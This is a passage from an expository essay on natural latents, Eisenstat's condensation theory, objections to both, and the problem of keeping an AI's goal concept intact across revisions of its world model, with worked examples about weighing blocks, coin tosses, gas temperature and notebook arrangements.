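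Their theorem is about latent variables, which are quantities that a mind does not observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, and let Alice and Bob be two agents who give the same probability to every combination of values for them. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable Λ, and Bob may use a completely different one. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

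- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose every block weighs either 1 or 10 kilograms, and two scales weigh the same block, each with its own random error of less than 1 kilogram. Let Λ be whether the block is heavy. Alice can determine Λ from either reading. Once she knows Λ, one reading doesn't help her predict the other, because the scales' errors are independent. So Λ is a natural latent.

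The theorem assumes that Bob's latent variable also meets the mediation condition, meaning it fully explains why the two readings are correlated. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any such latent Bob uses. Bob may think in terms of lead and cork, or of numbers of atoms, but his latent must determine whether the block is heavy.

For any fixed value of Bob's latent, the two readings are independent, yet the value of Λ that Alice works out from the first always equals the one she works out from the second. Two independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary. So Λ has a single value for each value of Bob's latent, which makes it a function of that latent.

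Wentworth and Lorell also show that Alice's latent must meet the redundancy condition if it is to be a function of every latent Bob is allowed to use. Bob may use the first reading itself, because once he knows it, it gives him no more information about the second. Alice must then be able to work out her latent from the first reading alone. Bob may also use the second reading, so she must be able to work it out from that reading alone too.

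The guarantee holds in only one direction, since Bob's concept may contain much more than Alice's. But if both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so the two agents have the same concept under different names.

Exact natural latents are rare. If blocks could have any weight between 1 and 10 kilograms, the two readings would tend to agree about much more than whether a block was heavy, so Heavy would fail the mediation condition. The exact weight would meet that condition but fail the redundancy condition, because neither scale is perfect. Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow small errors, which they measure in bits, where the result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority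 in the other. This implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

Their main physical example is the temperature of a gas in a closed box. Measuring any small region gives almost the same temperature, and collisions between molecules soon destroy any other information that one region carries about distant ones. A mind that predicts the gas well will therefore probably have something equivalent to temperature in its language. De Blanc's agent, whose goal was to control the temperature of a region, could then lose the word "atom" and still find temperature in its new model.

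### Condensation

Natural latents concern one concept at a time. Sam Eisenstat, whose ideas influenced Kaarel's argument for endless revision, published a theory in 2025 about how to divide a whole body of information into concepts. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with every question it helps to answer, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to keep the pile of fetched notebooks as small as possible.

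Suppose that fluid mechanics needs 30 pages of its own, population dynamics needs another 30, and both rely on the same 20 pages about differential equations. Here are three ways to arrange the notebooks:

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one subject | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 80 | 80 |
| One notebook per subject, with the shared pages copied into each | 50 | 100 |
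| A separate notebook for differential equations | 50 | 80 |

The last arrangement is never worse than the others, and it gives differential equations a place of their own, as a sensible person would. Ordinary data compression would not produce this arrangement, because it aims only to shorten the whole collection and often makes it unreadable. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) makes a similar criticism of information theory in general, which can measure what information a mind keeps but hardly constrains how the mind organises it.

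A condensation is perfect if the clerk never fetches more information than the answers require. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions roughly correspond. In the words of *Elementary condensation* (2026), a short introduction to the theory, "there is a right answer" to which concepts are in the data. The new concepts need not be definable in the old vocabulary, so the theory allows words like Heavy.

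Demski suggests in *Condensation and relevance* (2026) that people often call this kind of representation "symbolic" because a typical question needs only a few small pieces of the information. If so, a mind that organised its knowledge well would have a reason to think in symbols. But the theorem assumes a fixed list of questions. Suppose visitors start to ask about economics, which needs only 12 of the 20 pages in the notebook on differential equations. The best arrangement now splits that notebook in two. The two new notebooks together still contain the old concept, but a mind whose list of questions keeps growing may have to keep dividing its concepts.

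### Objections and open problems

According to Demski, some collections of questions have no condensation that is close to perfect. The theory also leaves out the computation needed to answer questions from the notebooks, and its rule of fetching every notebook with a matching tag is rather artificial.

*Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes cases where two minds' concepts don't match one to one. For an exact match, the concepts have to be well separated in scale. In a picture of a tree, the branches help to show the tree's overall shape, so a mind can't neatly separate what it knows about the tree from what it knows about a branch. Another case is a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps forwards or backwards at random. One mind might summarise the walk by its position after 500 steps, then after 250 and 750, and so on, while another uses different times. No position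 in one summary corresponds exactly to a position in the other, but a few positions in one usually come close to determining any given position in the other. The post also gives an example with biased dice that works well, and calls for less artificial examples.

In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research, Wentworth writes that natural latents determine what information a mind has to pass around but give much less guidance on how to represent it. They may show which variables belong in a law, such as temperature and pressure, without showing what the law is.

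Some commenters on that post doubt that the approach will reach the concepts that matter most for goals. One argues that ideas such as love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so they may be natural for people but not for an AI. Another compares looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy, since minds keep growing in structure as well as content and thousands of separate ideas are involved. Researchers also disagree about how similar minds are underneath. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks converge on common representations. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, dispute the proposal that all sufficiently capable systems converge on universal ones.

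Another difficulty, raised in the comments, is that a mind may not store its goal in one place. Wentworth hopes to find a suitable concept inside an AI and direct the AI's planning at it. One critic replies that a person's values are spread across habits, principles and ways of settling conflicts, so giving someone a precise new goal for life might be as hard as designing a new mind. Another commenter answers that people can easily make plans for goals they don't have, which suggests that planning can be redirected, at least for a while. A symbolic system with an explicit utility function avoids this difficulty only if its behaviour actually depends on that function.

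### Carrying a goal through many revisions

Even when a goal rests on a natural latent, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and the mind still has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate must do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which latents. A wrong translation could be hard to detect if it agreed with the right one in every ordinary case.

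The theorem also requires the old and new models to make the same predictions about the observations that fix the concept. A mind often changes its language because its predictions were wrong, and then this condition may fail where the change is greatest. But the models can still disagree about other observations. Newton's and Einstein's theories almost agree about slow objects, so observations of slow objects could fix a concept of mass. Those observations would not show whether the warehouse program should count the motion of its blocks toward their mass, because the two meanings of mass differ noticeably only at speeds the program had never observed.

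Small errors can also add up. Suppose each new language determines the previous one's goal concept to within 0.01 bits. After 100 revisions, the uncertainty about the original concept could be as much as 1 bit, which is the maximum for a yes-or-no concept, so the bound guarantees nothing. The mind can avoid this buildup by comparing each new version directly with the first. As long as the newest model still agrees with the original about the original observations, the theorem applies to those two models and the errors in between don't matter. This requires the mind to keep its first model and a record of its first sensors' readings, even if they come to seem primitive.

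A perfect translation would still leave some new questions open. If two states in a new model correspond to the same state in the old one, de Blanc's method must give them the same score. Suppose the robot learns that the lead paint on some of its blocks is poisoning the people who handle them. The old model had no word for poison, so a faithful translation of the old goal gives the same score to a tower of safe blocks and a tower of poisonous ones. The designers would certainly care about the difference, but the robot could find that out only by asking them or by knowing more about what they wanted than the goal specified.
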